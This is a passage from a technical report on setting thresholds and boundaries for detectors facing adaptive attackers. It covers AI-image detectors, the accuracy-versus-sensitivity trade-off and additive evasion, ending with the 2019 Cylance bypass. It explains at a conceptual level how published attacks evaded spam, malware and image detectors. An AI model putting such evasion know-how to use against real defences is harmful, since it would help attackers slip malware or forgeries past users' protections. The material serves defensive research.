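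The likelihood ratio at a score s is e^(3s − 4.5). Together with the attack rate, it determines how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a threshold at s to be best. With one attack per thousand inputs, a threshold of 2.33 is best if a miss is about 83 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 1.5 is best if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad, and 0.5 is best if it is about 20,000 times as bad.

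Once the attackers have adapted, the obvious response is to lower the threshold until the detector catches 75% of attacks again. This means moving it from 2.33 to 1.33, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to 9%. If the attackers lower their scores by another point, getting back to 75% means flagging 37% of innocent inputs.

If a miss still counts as much as 83 false alarms, even the first of these steps is a mistake. After the attackers adapt, leaving the threshold at 2.33 gives a loss equivalent to about 62,000 false alarms per million inputs. Lowering it to 1.33 raises the loss to about 112,000, which is more than the 83,000 from switching the detector off. The loss is now lowest at a threshold of about 2.25, close to the old one. If the attackers lowered their scores by another point, the best threshold would rise to about 3, because the score would separate the classes too poorly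 to justify many false alarms. The detector would then catch only 2% of attacks.

This calculation assumes a fixed number of attacks. In reality, a high threshold may attract more attacks, which is a reason to set it somewhat lower. That still doesn't justify pursuing a particular true positive rate regardless of the effect on innocent people.

The two-feature detector from the previous section shows how many false positives can result from lowering the threshold to keep up with attackers. Once attackers removed the artefact a, the rule that flagged inputs with 4a + b above 8.5 caught almost none of them. Lowering the threshold to about −1.1 would bring the true positive rate back to 69%, but the false positive rate would be 60%. The rule that used only b caught the same 69% with a false positive rate of 31%. The combined rule does worse because most of the variation in 4a + b now comes from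 a, which no longer carries any information about attacks, and changing the threshold can't remove that noise.

### Accuracy and sensitivity to manipulation

The theorem by Al Makdah and colleagues, that the most accurate boundary is never the least sensitive to manipulation, makes part of this exact. Let A(y; θ) be the accuracy of a detector with boundary points y, when the parameters θ describe the two classes. For normal distributions, θ contains the two means and the two standard deviations. An opponent manipulates data by changing θ. The sensitivity is the effect of the most damaging small change to a single parameter:

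$$S(y;\theta)=\max_i\left|\frac{\partial A(y;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

The slope of the sensitivity S with respect to the boundary y is not zero at the most accurate boundary, y*, so moving the boundary slightly in one direction lowers S.

The proof starts from the fact that accuracy is flat at its peak, so ∂A/∂y = 0 at y*. This stays true if θ changes, provided y* moves to the new peak. Differentiating with respect to a parameter θ_j gives

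$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\frac{\partial A}{\partial\theta_j}=-\frac{\partial^2A}{\partial y^2}\,\frac{\partial y^*}{\partial\theta_j}$$

The left side measures how moving the boundary changes the damage done by a manipulation of θ_j. The right side is nonzero if accuracy curves downward at the peak and the best boundary depends on θ_j. So if the manipulation would change the best boundary, the current boundary is not the one that best withstands it. The theorem requires this to hold for at least one boundary point, and one parameter to matter more than all the others.

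In a numerical example, Al Makdah and colleagues compare two detectors for the two classes described earlier. One is the most accurate detector possible, which flags only a middle band of measurements, and the other flags a wider band. The error rates below follow from the distributions.

| | Most accurate band | Wider band |
|---|---|---|
| Flags measurements between | 3.65 and 18.78 | 1.83 and 20.60 |
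| True positive rate | 90% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 41% |
| Sensitivity | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy on natural data | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy after attacks become more spread out | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy after both classes change | 68.1% | 69.4% |

In the first manipulation, the standard deviation of the attacks rises from 4 to 7. In the second, the means of the two classes move towards each other and both classes spread out. The wider band does better in both cases, as the theorem suggests. It is 40% less sensitive, and it gains roughly one point of accuracy under attack but loses about one point on natural data. On accuracy alone, it is the better choice only if manipulation is present about half the time or more. It is less sensitive here because it flags more inputs from both classes, including 41% of innocent ones.

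The theorem doesn't always support lowering the threshold, or changing it at all. In the one-score example with equally common classes and a threshold of 1.5, an opponent does equal damage by lowering the scores of attacks or raising the scores of innocent inputs. Lowering the threshold reduces the damage from the first tactic but increases it from the second. The theorem's condition fails because two parameters tie for the most damaging. Al Makdah and colleagues give a similar case in which the trade-off disappears.

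*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) reaches a matching result for opponents who can move any input, of either class, by up to a fixed distance. For two normally distributed classes with the same spread, the most accurate boundary is also the most robust one if the classes are equally common. If one class is more common, the most robust boundary is in a different place from the most accurate one.

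The best threshold may rise when opponents can manipulate innocent inputs as well as attacks. Suppose the one-score detector again faces one attack per thousand inputs, and a miss is as bad as 83 false alarms. If opponents can shift any score by up to 0.5, the best threshold rises from 2.33 to about 2.75, because there are 999 innocent inputs to push over the threshold for every attack to pull under it. A designer worried only about evasion might have lowered the threshold instead. So before adjusting a threshold for robustness, a designer needs to know whether opponents can manipulate innocent inputs too.

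Better evidence avoids the trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity. Al Makdah and colleagues prove that, for two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same fixed spread, moving the means further apart makes detectors both more accurate and less sensitive. If the means in the one-score example were 4 apart instead of 3, accuracy at the midpoint would rise from 93% to 98% and sensitivity would fall by more than half. The trade-off applies to moving a boundary through given data, not to adding a feature that attackers can't easily change.

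### When the default threshold no longer fits

Sometimes a detector still ranks inputs well but has the wrong threshold. This often happens when detectors of AI-generated images are used on images from a generator that was not in their training data. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that detectors trained on equal numbers of real and fake images are still biased towards "real" on new generators. This is probably because they learned to detect the flaws of particular generators and to classify images without those flaws as real.

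Other tests show the same pattern. *REALIS* (2026) reports that the detector LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 on one set of images but flagged only 12% of the fakes, because it scored nearly all images, real and fake, below the default threshold of 0.5. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the detector AIDE flagged 54% of a set of fake faces and about 5% of the real ones. Moving its threshold from 0.5 to 0.154 raised accuracy from 74.6% to 79.1%, but that threshold was fitted to the test images, which inflates the gain.

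Yang and colleagues correct the problem by adding a single number to the score. Their argument begins with what the score means. A detector trained in the usual way outputs a logit f(x), the logarithm of the odds that image x is fake, and flags the image when f(x) is above zero. On the training data, the ideal logit is

$$f(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x\mid\text{fake})}{p(x\mid\text{real})}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

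where "old" refers to the generator used in training and π is the share of images that are fake. For a new generator, the correct log odds have the same form with "new" in place of "old". If real images haven't changed, subtracting one from the other gives the amount missing from the old score:

$$\Delta(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x\mid\text{fake})}{p_{\text{old}}(x\mid\text{fake})}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

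The detector should flag an image when f(x) + Δ(x) is above zero. In general, Δ is unknown and differs from image to image. Yang and colleagues assume that its first term is roughly the same for all of the new generator's images, on the grounds that a generator's quirks are systematic. Since the second term is a constant, Δ can then be treated as a single number, and the only correction is to flag images when f(x) is above −Δ.

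They estimate the new threshold from a small sample of the images they want to judge, usually 100. If the sample has labels, they estimate the score distributions for real and fake images and pick the threshold with the fewest expected errors, weighting both classes equally. If it has no labels, they set the threshold to the sample's average score.

Yang and colleagues tried this on nine detectors. On a benchmark with 16 generators, the labelled version raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on the detector. On GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators, it raised accuracy by 4.9 to 16.2 points. The detector RINE gained the most, with its average accuracy on GenImage rising from 81.8% to 97.9%. Its accuracy on images from one generator, GLIDE, rose from 53% to 97%. RINE had already been separating those images from real ones almost perfectly, and its low accuracy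 came from the default threshold. The correction also helped with compressed images, and ten sample images were enough for stable results.

These are large gains for a change that takes less than a millisecond to compute. But they are gains in accuracy, which doesn't show how many more real images the detectors flagged. For RINE on GLIDE it can't be many, because the two error rates add up to about 5%. CNNSpot, an older detector, reached only 76% accuracy on Midjourney images even after the gain. Its two error rates still add up to almost 50%, and the owner would want to know how much of that is false alarms.

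The correction does much less when the scores of real and fake images overlap. Chameleon contains nearly 15,000 real photographs and about 11,000 fakes that had all fooled human judges. All nine detectors started with accuracies between 57% and 63% on this set, where calling every image real would score about 58%. With labels, the correction brought them to between 59% and 67%. Without labels, it made three of them worse, one by more than five points. On GenImage's BigGAN images, the unlabelled version lowered CNNSpot's accuracy from 50% to 38%, so it must have flagged a larger share of the real images than of the fakes.

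### An opponent who chooses the shift

The people who build image generators mostly aren't trying to get past any particular detector. Their images differ from older ones in a consistent way because one model made them all, whereas an opponent has no reason to be consistent.

The correction works if new fakes still tend to score higher than real images, which is a weaker condition than a constant shift. Taken literally, a constant shift means that every image from the new generator is more probable than before by the same factor. Because probabilities must add up to one, the new generator could then make only images that the old one also made, in the same relative proportions, and hardly any new generator does this. In the one-score example, if all attackers lower their scores by 1, the shift is not constant because the first term of Δ depends on the score, but a single new threshold is still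 the best possible response.

So the correction can follow an opponent who moves every attack by the same amount, but the detector becomes less accurate. Suppose attacks and innocent inputs are equally common and the owner refits the threshold after each move. The threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.0 after the attackers move one point, and to 0.5 after they move another. The true positive rate falls from 93% to 84% and then 69%, while the false positive rate rises from 7% to 16% and then 31%.

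An uneven shift is worse. Suppose half of the attackers change nothing while the other half lower their scores by 3, which makes them look exactly like innocent inputs. If every attacker had instead lowered their score by the average, 1.5 points, refitting the threshold would have let the detector catch 77% of attacks with a false positive rate of 23%. With the uneven shift, the best threshold is still the original 1.5, and the detector catches half of the attacks. Refitting doesn't help because no threshold can separate the lowered scores from innocent ones.

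The labelled version is also hard to use in practice. A balanced sample of 100 needs 50 attacks, and if one input in a thousand is an attack, someone would have to sort about 50,000 inputs to find them. By then the attackers may have changed tactics again. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* instead fixes each threshold on validation data before testing on new generators. This gives a more realistic estimate of how an unattended detector will perform, but it leaves the detector exposed to the drift that Yang and colleagues correct.

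The unlabelled version avoids the sorting but needs a balanced sample. When half of the inputs are attacks, the average score in the one-score example is 1.5, which is the right threshold. With one attack per thousand inputs, the average is 0.003, and a detector using that as its threshold would flag half of all innocent inputs. As attacks become rarer, the threshold should rise under the likelihood-ratio rule, but the average score falls.

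An opponent can also move an average on purpose. In a sample of 50 innocent inputs and 50 attacks, the threshold would rise from 1.5 to 2.2 if ten of the attacks were blatant and scored 10 each. The detector would catch those ten but miss 21% of ordinary attacks, up from 7%.

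## Choosing which class to model closely

Moving a detector's threshold does little to change the shape of its decision boundary, which determines how the detector treats inputs unlike anything in the training data. The detector lets such inputs through if the boundary is drawn closely around known attacks, but flags them if it is drawn closely around innocent inputs.

### How the innocent class becomes a sink

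Suppose an image detector measures two features, a and b. Among real photographs, both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The known fakes come from one generator, whose images cluster around a = 5 and b = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature. A newer generator's images cluster around a = 0 and b = 5 with the same standard deviation, and the developer has never seen any of them.

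The developer could draw a circle of radius 2 around the centre of the known fakes and flag everything inside it, or draw a circle of radius 3.8 around the centre of the real photographs and flag everything outside it.

| | Flag inside the circle around known fakes | Flag outside the circle around real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| True positive rate, known generator | over 99.9% | 99% |
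| True positive rate, new generator | 0% | 99% |

The two detectors look equally good on existing data, so ordinary training does little to favor the one that also catches the new generator. In practice, training tends to produce the one that misses it, because a single generator's trace is easier to learn than everything real photographs have in common.

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, diagnosed this problem in image detectors and introduced the term "sink class" for it. They tested a neural network trained on 720,000 images, half of them real and half made by ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs were a common type of image generator before today's diffusion models. The network still caught around 60% of the fakes from two other GANs. In a test on a latent diffusion model, it caught only 3% of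 the fakes and correctly passed 99.6% of the real images. Its accuracy on that test was 51%, about the same as guessing, because it called almost everything real.

The network's internal features showed the same asymmetry. ProGAN's images formed one compact cluster, and everything else, including the diffusion fakes, fell into a second, looser one. Ojha and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to detect a repeating pattern that GANs leave in fine detail. Diffusion models don't produce this pattern, but it was enough to separate the training images, so the network didn't have to learn anything about real photographs.

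A better threshold would not have fixed this network. When Ojha and colleagues picked the best threshold for each test set, which requires knowing the correct labels, average accuracy rose from 65% to 76%, but it stayed at or below 63% on latent diffusion images. The single-number correction by Yang and colleagues works when a detector still ranks images well, which this network mostly did not do.

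Their remedy was to use features from CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions, without training it further to detect fakes. To classify a new image, they used these features to find the most similar images in a stored collection of real photographs and ProGAN fakes, and used those images' labels. This method was right 82% to 84% of the time on unfamiliar types of generators, compared with 53% to 58% for the trained networks. When they instead trained the CLIP network itself to separate real from fake, the sink class came back, so the training caused the problem, not the choice of network.

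### What an opponent gains from empty space

A new generator's images land in the empty part of the feature space by accident, but an opponent can search for that part deliberately. In the two-feature example, an opponent with a fake at a = 5 can get past the first detector by raising b above 2. This makes the image even less like a real photograph, and the second detector still flags it.

The second detector is easier to evade, though, for an opponent who can reduce the trace itself. That opponent has to lower a by 2 to pass the first detector but by only 1.2 to pass the second. Enclosing the innocent class removes the easy ways to evade detection, but it helps only if opponents find it hard to imitate innocent inputs.

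In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) changed an image of a handwritten 3 step by step, each time in the direction that moved the classifier's score fastest towards "7". The classifier soon classified the image as a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. When they also made the attack favour images close to genuine 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

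They then tested malicious-PDF detectors that counted keywords in each file. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing objects tends to break a PDF. With thresholds set for a 0.5% false positive rate, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

Biggio and colleagues concluded that developers should enclose the legitimate class more tightly. They suggested penalising "blind spots", regions that the detector treats as legitimate even though they contain few training examples. An attacker would then have to make a malicious file resemble legitimate ones, which may be impossible if it must also contain a working exploit. They only sketched this defence and expected it to raise the false positive rate.

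### Why enclosure alone often fails

A one-class detector follows the advice literally. It trains only on innocent examples, learns a region that contains most of them, and flags everything outside it.

This gets harder as the number of features grows. Suppose the two-feature detector also measures 98 features that vary in the same way in real photographs and fakes, so they don't help tell them apart. The circle around the real photographs becomes a sphere in 100 dimensions. Random variation in the useless features adds up, so a typical real photograph lies about 10 units from the centre and a typical known fake about 11. To keep the false positive rate at 0.07%, the developer has to expand the sphere to a radius of about 12.3, and the detector catches only about 4% of the fakes. A detector trained on both classes can learn to ignore the 98 useless features, but a one-class detector has no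 examples that show which features are useless.

Enclosure also fails if the innocent class is broad and the attacks fall inside it. In the single-measurement example from the start of this report, innocent inputs had a standard deviation of 9 and attacks were centred 9 from the innocent mean. A one-class detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag measurements more than 17.6 from that mean and catch under 2% of attacks.

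Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *SimLBR*, tested pure enclosure on images by training a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for drawing such a region, on features of real images from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. On two benchmarks, the SVM did substantially worse than their proposed method, which also uses fakes in training. Their explanation is that the features of realistic fakes are often close to those of real photographs, so the fakes don't reliably fall outside the region.

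But training only on real images can work with better features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealNet*, remove information about what an image depicts, which leaves real images in a more compact cluster. They then distort the features of real images to create artificial counterexamples and train a classifier to separate them from the originals. They report accuracy 4.5 points above the previous best methods. That fits the 100-dimensional example, where most of the difficulty came from irrelevant variation.

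### One-and-a-half-class detectors

A third option, the "one-and-a-half-class" design, combines the two approaches. Biggio and others proposed it for spam and malware in 2015, and Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi adapted it to photographs in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection* (2019). Their detectors look for signs of resizing, smoothing with a median filter, or contrast enhancement.

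Each detector contains four SVMs. The first three examine 686 statistics about differences between neighbouring pixels. One learns to separate untouched photographs from manipulated ones, another learns a boundary around the untouched photographs, and the third learns a boundary around the manipulated ones. The fourth SVM receives only their three scores, learns which combinations untouched photographs produce, and flags any image whose combination looks different. When tuning the fourth SVM, Barni and colleagues gave the miss rate nine times the weight of the false positive rate.

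They then simulated an attacker who knows everything about the detector and changes the pixels of a manipulated photograph until it passes. The table compares the full system with its two-class SVM used alone. Distortion is the average squared change per pixel.

| | Resizing | Median filter | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, two-class SVM alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, SVM enclosing untouched photographs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
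| AUROC, full system | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attack on the two-class SVM: share that fools it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same attack: share that fools the full system | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack on the full system: share that fools it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distortion, attack on the two-class SVM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Distortion, attack on the full system | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The full system loses almost no ordinary accuracy and stops every attack designed for the simpler detector. An attacker who knows about the full system still always succeeds, but has to distort the image 1.6 to 2.7 times as much. That is a real improvement, though even a distortion of 0.60 means a typical change of less than one brightness level out of 255, which nobody would see.

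The successful attacks on the full system suggest that its design wastes some evidence. The two one-class SVMs in the first stage still classified at least 77% of the attacked images correctly. The final model passed those images anyway, mainly because the attack had pushed the two-class score so far towards "untouched". A rule that raised an alarm whenever any of the three models flagged an image would have stopped most of these attacks. It would also have raised more false alarms, and an attacker who knew the rule would have targeted all three.

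### Blending fakes into real images

Dhakal and colleagues agree with Biggio's advice to enclose the innocent class, but they use known fakes to help place the boundary. Their argument is that generators change constantly while real photographs change slowly, so the fake class should be the sink. Their method, SimLBR, takes the DINOv3 features of a real image, L_R, and of a fake, L_F, and mixes them:

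$$L=\alpha L_R+(1-\alpha)L_F,\qquad \alpha\sim\text{Uniform}(0.5,\,0.8)$$

It labels the mixture fake. A small neural network then learns to separate unmixed real images from mixtures, so every "fake" it trains on is at least half real. In the two-feature example, mixing a photograph at a = 0 with a fake at a = 5 gives points between a = 1 and a = 2.5, which forces the boundary much closer to the real photographs. If α is always close to 1, the network has to put nearly identical inputs in different classes, and if α is too low, the mixtures are too easy to recognise.

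The hardest test was Chameleon, the collection of fakes that had all fooled human judges. None of the ten earlier detectors in the comparison exceeded 63% accuracy on it, and the CLIP-based method of Ojha and colleagues caught 3% of the fakes when its stored examples came from ProGAN. SimLBR did far better. The table also includes results for the same classifier trained on DINOv3 features without mixing.

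| Training fakes | Mixing | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | no | 7% | 1% | 60% |
| ProGAN | yes | 76% | 9% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | no | 89% | 13% | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | yes | 93% | 20% | 86% |

Mixing made a very large difference with ProGAN fakes. With fakes from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, the unmixed classifier was slightly more accurate than the mixed one, so the improvement over earlier detectors came from DINOv3. Mixing had roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold, catching a few more fakes and flagging many more real images. Dhakal and colleagues reply that the unmixed classifier relies on traces specific to diffusion models and fails on GANs. Their other results support this. On two broader benchmarks, mixing added 1 and 6 points of accuracy for generators of the same type as the training generator,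 and 10 and 13 points for generators of a different type.

These comparisons use accuracy at a fixed threshold, so they don't show how much of the gain could have come from changing the threshold alone. The false positive rates are also high for most uses. If one image in 100 is fake, a detector with the ProGAN row's 76% detection rate and 9% false positive rate raises about twelve false alarms for every fake it catches.

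It is also unclear whether SimLBR encloses the real photographs. In the two-feature example, mixing adds counterexamples only between the real photographs and the known fakes, not in the direction of b, where the new generator's images lie. The method should therefore work best when the features place new fakes in roughly the same direction as old ones. DINOv3 may do this, but its predecessor DINOv2 apparently doesn't, since mixing brought no gain on Chameleon with DINOv2 features.

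### The case for ignoring signs of realness

*Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) argues for nearly the opposite policy. Lee also helped diagnose the sink class. The paper says a detector should look only for traces of a generator, calling an image fake if it finds them and real if it doesn't. Anything else that seems to indicate a real photograph may be an accident of the training data, or something a better generator will soon reproduce.

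Their main example of an accident involves WEBP, an image compression format. Two published detectors, called Corvi and Rajan after their first authors, were trained on real photographs from the LSUN collection. Its creators had compressed the photographs with WEBP and then saved them in another format that preserved the traces of compression. The training fakes lacked these traces, so the detectors learned to treat WEBP compression as a sign that an image was real.

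To confirm this, Rajan and Lee trained one detector with LSUN photographs and one without. They tested both on 500 real images and 500 fakes, compressing only the fakes. As compression increased, the detector trained with LSUN became worse at ranking fakes above real images. Leaving LSUN out reduced the problem. But developers often don't know the history of their training photographs, so they can't rely on removing the bad ones.

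The remedy changes only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features h_i, none of which can be negative. The last layer gives each feature a weight w_i and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{w_i>0}w_ih_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_ih_i+b\Big)$$

Here b is a constant and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning "fake". Features with negative weights can only make an image look more real. Rajan and Lee train a detector in the usual way, then freeze the earlier layers, restart the last layer from zero, and train it again, setting any negative weights to zero after each step. The retrained detectors were much more robust to WEBP compression, even though LSUN was still in their training data and the procedure isn't specific to WEBP. Retraining also made Corvi better at detecting fakes that had been reduced in size.

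Rajan and Lee found the same weakness in images that had not been compressed or resized. Older latent diffusion models reproduce fine details such as text poorly, so a detector might learn that fine detail indicates a real photograph. FLUX, a newer generator in the same family, reproduces such detail well. Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 real photographs through the image encoders and decoders of an older model and FLUX. The Corvi detector often found stronger signs of realness and weaker signs of fakeness in the FLUX versions.

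The table gives average precision, a measure of ranking with a maximum of 100. Random ranking would score about 33 on the first two rows and 5 on the last. The last row uses real photographs in which a generator had repainted half the area of each picture.

| | Corvi | Corvi, retrained | Rajan | Rajan, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 57 | 99 | 81 | 91 |
| aMUSEd, another newer generator | 89 | 99.8 | 87 | 98 |
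| Partly repainted photographs | 6 | 97 | 50 | 99.7 |

The last row best supports this approach. The unaltered part of a partly repainted photograph contains plenty of evidence that it is real, but that evidence doesn't indicate whether someone has altered the rest. A detector that lets the real part offset the repainted part will miss the forgery. Malware researchers also forbid negative weights for this reason, as the next section explains.

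The retrained Corvi detector also outperformed a method that uses general-purpose CLIP features on a set of FLUX images that included compressed and resized ones. It scored 94, while two versions of the CLIP-based method scored 35 and 38.

Still, the constraint applies only to the last layer. Earlier layers can learn a feature that becomes active when some sign of realness is missing, and the last layer can give that feature a positive weight. Rajan and Lee think this is why their method worked badly when they trained the whole network under the constraint. A constrained detector can also still rely on false signs of fakeness. Enlarging a real photograph still made the retrained Corvi detector more likely to classify it as fake.

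### Whether signs of fakeness are any better

Others have confirmed that detectors lean towards "real" for bad reasons. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) found that common image processing strongly affected several of the six detectors they tested. In *Dissect and Prune*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that the Corvi detector correctly passed 99.9% of real images in a test with FLUX but caught only 21.5% of the fakes. Another detector, which examines relationships between neighbouring pixels, caught 95.9% of fakes before routine processing such as compression and 12.2% afterwards. Its accuracy on real images rose from 67% to 94% because it now called almost everything real.

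Kim and colleagues dispute the idea that signs of fakeness are the ones to keep. They used an image generator to repaint a rectangle in each of about 6,400 real photographs, so that they knew exactly which pixels were fake. For each of a detector's 2,048 final features, they measured the average activation inside the rectangle and subtracted the average outside it:

$$S_k=\mu_{\text{in}}^{(k)}-\mu_{\text{bg}}^{(k)}$$

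A high score means that feature k responds mainly to generated pixels, and a strongly negative score means that it responds mainly to real ones. When they compressed the images with WEBP, features at both extremes changed more than those in the middle. Their method, DEAR, therefore removes the features at both extremes and retrains the last layer on the rest. They report that this makes detectors more robust to new generators and to image processing.

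This partly contradicts Stay-Positive, which would keep the features that respond most strongly to generated pixels. But some of the pattern may come from how it was measured. A feature with large values tends to have both a large difference between the two regions and a large absolute change under compression, even if that change is small relative to the feature's size. Dividing each feature by its usual size before the comparison would help test this explanation. Both methods do imply that developers shouldn't trust features that respond strongly to real pixels.

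### A detector that trains on no fakes

A newer detector suggests that developers may not have to choose between the classes in quite this way. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use models that place images and text in the same feature space. They subtract the position of the phrase "a real image" from that of "an AI-generated image" to get a direction, then score each image by how far it lies along that direction.

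With one recent model, PE-Core, this simple procedure had an average AUROC of 0.957 across 24 test sets, higher than any of the 11 trained detectors in the comparison. With an older CLIP model, the average was only 0.557. The newer models probably do better because their training data included many AI-generated images with captions identifying them as such. So the method does depend on examples of fakes, but they are far more varied than those a detector's developer would normally collect.

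The full version, SaySee, averages the directions from many pairs of sentences, such as descriptions of a real painting and an AI-generated painting of the same subject. It also uses real images to correct for features that wrongly raise the fakeness score. Before this correction, real paintings, screenshots and other non-photographic images scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than real photographs. SaySee estimates an image's type and how it was compressed or resized, then subtracts the rise in score found in real images of that kind.

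The corrected detector's average AUROC was 0.982, against 0.940 for the best existing one. The gap was wider on the newest generators, at 0.963 against 0.900. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier, built on the same underlying model, on about 320,000 images with fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It did worse than SaySee, evidently because training on one generator's fakes had narrowed the range of fakes the model could detect. SaySee's true positive and true negative rates averaged 93.7% at a fixed threshold, so its two error rates still add up to about 13%.

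### When each approach makes sense

A detector of generator traces raises an alarm when an image resembles the output of a particular family of generators, while an enclosure raises one for any image unlike the real images the developer collected. An enclosure's alarm may be enough to send a picture to an editor for a closer look, but a trace detector's alarm is much better grounds for accusing an artist of passing off machine-made work.

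Detecting traces makes most sense when the developer knows which generators matter. A company that wants to recognise the output of its own image generator can produce unlimited examples, compress and resize them in every common way, and retrain the detector with each release. A news organisation that receives pictures from strangers can't do this. If it relies on known traces, a picture from an unfamiliar generator will usually pass without any warning.

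Enclosing the innocent class works only if that class stays much the same. Dhakal and colleagues state this assumption and leave cases where it fails to future work. The assumption is plausible for what cameras capture, but a detector also responds to later processing, such as resizing and compression. When Xu and colleagues saved the same 80 photographs in 132 other combinations of size and compression, scores typically shifted by 0.9 standard deviations. A platform that adopted a new image format could therefore suddenly push many innocent pictures out of a tight enclosure. The assumption is weaker still for software, where developers release new legitimate programs every day.

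Enclosures are also more exposed to false-alarm attacks. In the two-feature example, an attacker who wants a real photograph flagged has to imitate the known generator's trace to fool the first detector, but can fool the second with any sufficiently odd change. This exposure matters little if an alarm leads to a quick human check, but it matters a great deal if an alarm automatically removes a competitor's pictures.

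Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests on new generators and routine image processing, which check for what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. Dhakal and colleagues call SimLBR robust to adversarial inputs because its accuracy fell only from 88% to 73% under the heaviest compression they tried, but compression isn't designed to fool SimLBR. An opponent who knew the detector used DINOv3 could search for small changes that move a fake's features towards those of real photographs. Barni and colleagues tested a fully informed opponent, who got every image through.

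## Deciding what evidence may cancel an alarm

Many detectors subtract points for signs of innocence. Suppose a file's harmful features add 5 points to its score, each harmless feature subtracts 1, and the detector raises an alarm at 3 or above. With no harmless features, the file scores 5 and triggers an alarm. If its author adds three, it scores 2 and passes with all its harmful features intact. An attack that only adds material is called additive evasion.

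Attackers can usually add to a malware file more easily than they can remove from it. The harmful code has to stay for the malware to work, but an attacker can nearly always put in something extra. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that the amount added hardly matters. The victim never looks at the code, so the additions don't have to look right the way changes to a forged photograph do.

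The good-word attacks that Lowd and Meek studied in 2005 were an early form. Adding nine well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past their maximum entropy filter, while naive Bayes took 29 words. Finding the best words took more than 60,000 test messages, but a spammer who sent about 4,000 could beat the maximum entropy filter with 20 words. Penalizing large weights more strongly forced spammers to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

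The only effective remedy they found was frequent retraining. Their attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the spammers in this experiment didn't look for new words after the retraining, so the results don't show how long the improvement would last.

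### The Cylance case

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry that relied on a neural network. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) explains that attackers only had to append certain text to their malware.

The parties disagreed about how often this worked. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that 88.5% of 384 malicious files passed as harmless. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, gives the researchers' success rate as about 85% and the vendor's figure as 50%. It adds that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate.

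Cylance also had a whitelisting function that could override the main model's verdict. According to Skylight Cyber, it compared each file as a whole with a few dozen known types of program. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added it to correct the main model's mistakes. They thought it would be hard to fool because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them difficult to change.

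The main model was much easier to fool because it treated text from one harmless program on the list as strong evidence that a file was safe, wherever that text appeared. The researchers suspected that Cylance had retrained the model to pass this program, which biased it towards the program's text. If so, an effort to reduce false positives had made evasion easier. Nobody would have noticed this from the error rates on ordinary files, since ordinary malware doesn't contain that text.

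BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component in certain circumstances. Three days after the disclosure, it released a patch that added checks for tampered features, made the model detect when some features had disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticises the researchers for publishing without telling the vendor first.

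The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but it did not expect an easy solution to the underlying problem. It thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", because people had already fooled similar neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes. It also thought the researchers' method for finding which features mattered would probably work on other security products. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

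Later evidence about the patch is mixed. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry had asked to check the fix, altered malware using the researchers' technique and some others, and that the updated business product caught every altered file. The next day, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition. These claims concern different products, so they can both be true. But a test with known techniques is weak evidence of how well the updated product would withstand an adaptive attack on the features that remained.

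### Detectors whose score cannot fall

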